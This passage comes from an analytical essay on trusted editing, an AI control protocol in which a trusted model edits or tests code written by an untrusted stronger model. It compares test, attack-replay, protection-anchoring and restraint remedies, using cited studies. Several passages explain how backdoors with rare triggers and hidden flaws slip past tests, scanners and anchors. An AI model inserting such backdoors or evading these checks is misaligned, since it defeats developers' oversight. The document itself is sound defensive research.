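A test can catch the flaw on day 30 only if its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the draft. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much this helps. They wrote short requests for Python functions that each left out an awkward case. One request was for a function that forces a number into a range, with no mention of what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one.

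A model wrote each function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code, and a model repaired any function that failed. A hidden set of tests judged the final program. On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 first drafts were faulty. The number that Sonnet's tests caught depended on what Sonnet had to work with:

| What the test writer had | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
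| The request | 0 |
| The request, and an instruction to plan its tests first | 2 |
| The request, and twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, and a reminder to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The specification as a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 |

After repair, every program was correct when Sonnet had the list of rules, compared with 60% when it had only the reminder. Most of the improvement came from the information rather than the list format, since a plain paragraph did nearly as well.

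The most interesting result for trusted editing comes from a version of the experiment with three writers, in which Sonnet tested drafts by the weaker Haiku 4.5, by itself and by the stronger Opus 4.8. With only the reminder, Sonnet caught 11 of Haiku's 15 faulty drafts, 7 of its own 15 and 2 of Opus's 11. With the rules, it caught all 41. So the weaker model had trouble thinking of the mistakes that a stronger one still makes, but could test for them once it had the rules. The numbers are small and come from only eight tasks, but they are the best evidence here that a specification can make up for a capability gap.

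A specification also protects correct work from bad tests. On three trickier functions, 33% of the checks Sonnet wrote without the specification rejected correct code, compared with none of those it wrote with the specification. In another task, a function had to format a duration, and the correct output for one hour was "1h". Without the specification, Sonnet wrote a test that required "1h 0m 0s", and the repair changed the program to match. An editor that invents its own tests can break a good draft in the same way, and the broken version will pass those tests.

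The benefit depends on the specification being complete. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty drafts. They call this a graceful decline, because the remaining tests were still accurate. But it is a bad way to fail when a flaw is hidden, because the tests pass and the developer has no sign that a rule is missing.

A rule also needs a test that triggers the flaw. One rule required a list to be split into pieces of at least one item. Sonnet tested a size of 0, which the faulty draft already rejected, and so missed that the draft accepted −1.

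Each function needed only about five rules, but someone has to know the ones for unusual cases. When a model inferred the rules from the request, it mostly restated the ordinary cases and recovered only part of the benefit. The strong model could probably write better rules, but they would not be independent of the draft. The editor shouldn't write the tests after reading the draft either. Haeri and Ghelichi hid the code from the test writer because a model that sees a bug tends to treat it as intended behavior.

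All of the faults in this study were accidental. A backdoor is harder to test for because its trigger is unusual. In the expense claims example, a rule that every claim must have an equal chance forbids skipping claims whose descriptions end in two spaces. But a test would reveal the backdoor only if it happened to include such a claim.

### Running a real attack

When there is a known attack on a program, the most direct test of a repair is to try the attack again. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 real vulnerabilities in Python software. They gave 12 models the vulnerable files and asked them to find and fix the problem. A repair counted only if the original attack no longer worked.

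The best model fixed 5 of the 23 vulnerabilities, and the average success rate was about 7%. Most failures came from changing the wrong part of the code. Telling the models the type of vulnerability made little difference, as Al-Maamari's results would suggest. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would very likely do better.

Repairs written by people can also leave a program open to attack. Wang and colleagues mention three widely used Python packages, PyYAML, Pillow and Django, in which an incomplete fix led to another vulnerability.

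Running attacks is a narrow remedy for trusted editing. Nobody can have an attack ready for an unknown flaw, and an attack can also fail because the patch broke the program. The test is more useful after a flaw has been fixed. If a company's software goes through the editor twenty times a year, running every known attack after each edit would show whether the editor had reopened an old hole.

### Locking protections in place

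Asking an editor to be careful about security makes new vulnerabilities less common but doesn't prevent them. Chen and colleagues ran 96 series of revisions with GPT-4o. When the prompts asked for better security, 28.6% of the series still ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, compared with 38.2% for prompts about speed, 44.5% for vague requests and 52.8% for new features. These four rates are probably approximate, because they average 41.0% while the paper gives 43.7% for all 96 series. Reports of past mistakes helped somewhat more in the code translation study, cutting the number of introduced flaws by about a third.

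A scanning tool is a stricter check than a prompt, but it can miss the deletion of a safeguard. In a second experiment, with GPT-5-Nano, Chen and colleagues rejected every revision in which a scanner found a new vulnerability. No series got worse by the scanner's count, but Claude Opus 4.5 read the code and found more security problems at the end than at the start in 20.8% of series, compared with 12.5% without any protection. They suggest that clean scans led the model to attempt larger changes. The percentages correspond to about 20 and 12 series, so the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the scanner reduced these problems.

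Their own system, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, turns existing protections into fixed requirements:

1. It searches the code for protections, such as functions whose names begin with "validate" and checks that stand between a user's input and a database. It records each one as an "anchor".
2. A model revises the code, with instructions to keep the anchors.
3. The system checks that the tests pass, the scanner finds nothing new, the change isn't too large and the anchors are still there.
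4. If any check fails, the model tries again with an explanation of what went wrong. After too many failures, the system restores the previous version.

With this system, Claude found more security problems at the end than at the start in only 2.1% of series. That figure can be compared with the 12.5% and 20.8%, but not with the 28.6%, because the 28.6% came from a different model and a scanner's count. The drawback was that the system completed only 77% of the requested revisions.

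Fixed requirements therefore seem to work much better than prompts at stopping an editor from deleting safeguards. How well they work depends on what the anchor records. In the wholesaler's `read_quantity` function, an anchor on the whole condition `n < 1 or n > 500` would have stopped the editor from removing the lower limit. An anchor that recorded only that the function raises an error would not have, because the edited version also raises one.

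But the system finds its anchors in the code it is revising. That suited this experiment, where the code started with all its defences. In trusted editing, the code comes from a model the developer doesn't trust. An anchor can preserve an inadequate check, and the system can't record a check that the draft never had. A developer could list the required protections instead, but that list would be a specification, and writing it would require someone who knows what the program should refuse.

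### Restraint

A developer can also limit the damage by having the editor first decide whether the draft needs changing and, if it does, change as little as possible.

Separating the decision to edit from the repair itself should help, because Jin and Chen found that models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain and correct them. One session could accept or reject each draft, and only the rejected drafts would go to an editor. If, for example, this step had stopped 10 of GPT-5.5's 13 regressions on Claude's programs but also blocked one of its three fixes, the edited set would have had 105 correct programs instead of 96. Claude got 106 right with no editing.

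Keeping edits small may matter less than deciding whether to edit at all, since Zhan and colleagues made repairs much smaller without reducing how often models broke correct programs. A stricter limit has had some success in translation. In *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025) used a separate model to mark each word of a draft translation as good or bad. The editor had to keep every phrase marked good, so it could only replace words marked bad and add new ones.

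The scores below measure roughly how many changes per 100 words a translation still needs to match a reference, so lower is better:

| | English to German | English to Hindi | English to Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Ordinary editor | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Editor that must keep the good phrases | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| The same, if every mark were correct | 17.74 | 19.43 | 17.31 |

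Restraint helped the German drafts most, relative to the ordinary editor's gain. The ordinary editor improved the score by only 0.15, while the restrained editor improved it by 0.80. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because the human correctors who produce the references also keep most of the draft's words.

As Deoghare and colleagues acknowledge, the main drawback is that the editor has to keep any wrong word the marking model passes as good. This is an occasional nuisance in translation but a serious problem in trusted editing, because a hidden flaw looks fine. The marking model will probably pass it, and the editor then can't remove it even by accident.

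The earlier formula for the chance that a flaw disappears was $c + (1-c)\,d\,h$. Restraint pushes $d$, the chance of an accidental change at the flaw, towards zero, which leaves only $c$, the chance that the editor recognises the flaw. With the earlier invented figures, the share of flaws removed falls from 51% to 30%.

A fully restrained editor is therefore a reviewer that can also make corrections. Using one may be sensible, but it lacks the main advantage that supporters claim editing has over review.

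### Settling the differences

A developer might keep some of that advantage by letting the editor rewrite freely and then checking each difference from the draft. The third refund edit differs from the draft on days 0 and 30. The shop's policy requires a refund on both days, so the edit is wrong about day 0 and the draft is wrong about day 30. Combining the draft's answer for day 0 with the edit's answer for day 30 gives a correct program, although nobody had suspected a problem with either day beforehand.

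None of the studies above tested this arrangement on hidden flaws, and it would miss some of them. If both versions contain the same flaw, comparing them won't reveal it. That could easily happen when the editor has read the strong model's work, as when three models copied Gemini's incomplete list of special characters. The comparison would also miss a backdoor if none of the generated inputs triggered it. Where the specification doesn't cover a difference, a person has to decide which version is right. This could take a lot of time, since about a quarter of the refactorings in the fuzzing study changed behaviour.

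Running two versions doesn't help with the memo about lifts, where the harm was in the weights and the shortlist. The council could protect itself by setting the weights and the minimum turnover before the strong model sees any bids. The model could still give Alder an unfairly low score for experience, but a score is easier to check than a weighting because the editor can compare it with Alder's record. But the council would lose the strong model's advice about what should count.

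New bugs and discarded work therefore seem largely preventable, at least where a program's results are easy to compare. Checks can stop a flaw in the original from surviving the edit only if someone knows the right behaviour, or if the editor happens to write something different and someone can tell which version is right.

| Remedy | Surviving flaw | Discarded correct work | New bug | Surviving aim |
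|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject any difference from the draft | Protects the flaw | Catches it if results change, but not if the program only gets slower | Catches it on inputs that someone tries | No help |
| Have a model compare the versions | Misses a faithful copy | Catches most cases in short programs | Catches most cases in short programs | No help |
| Test against a specification | Catches it if a rule and a test cover the case | Catches it if a rule and a test cover the case | Catches it if a rule and a test cover the case | Helps if the specification fixes the choices in advance |
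| Run known attacks | Catches only flaws that someone already knows | No help | Catches reopened holes | No help |
| Lock existing protections | Can preserve an inadequate check | Saves the protections it has recorded | Prevents some lost validation | No help |
| Restrain the editor | Leaves what the editor doesn't recognise | Prevents much of it | Reduces the number of chances to add one | No help |
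| Rewrite freely and settle each difference | Catches it if the versions differ there and someone can tell which is right | Restores it if the loss changes a result | Catches it on inputs that someone tries | No help |
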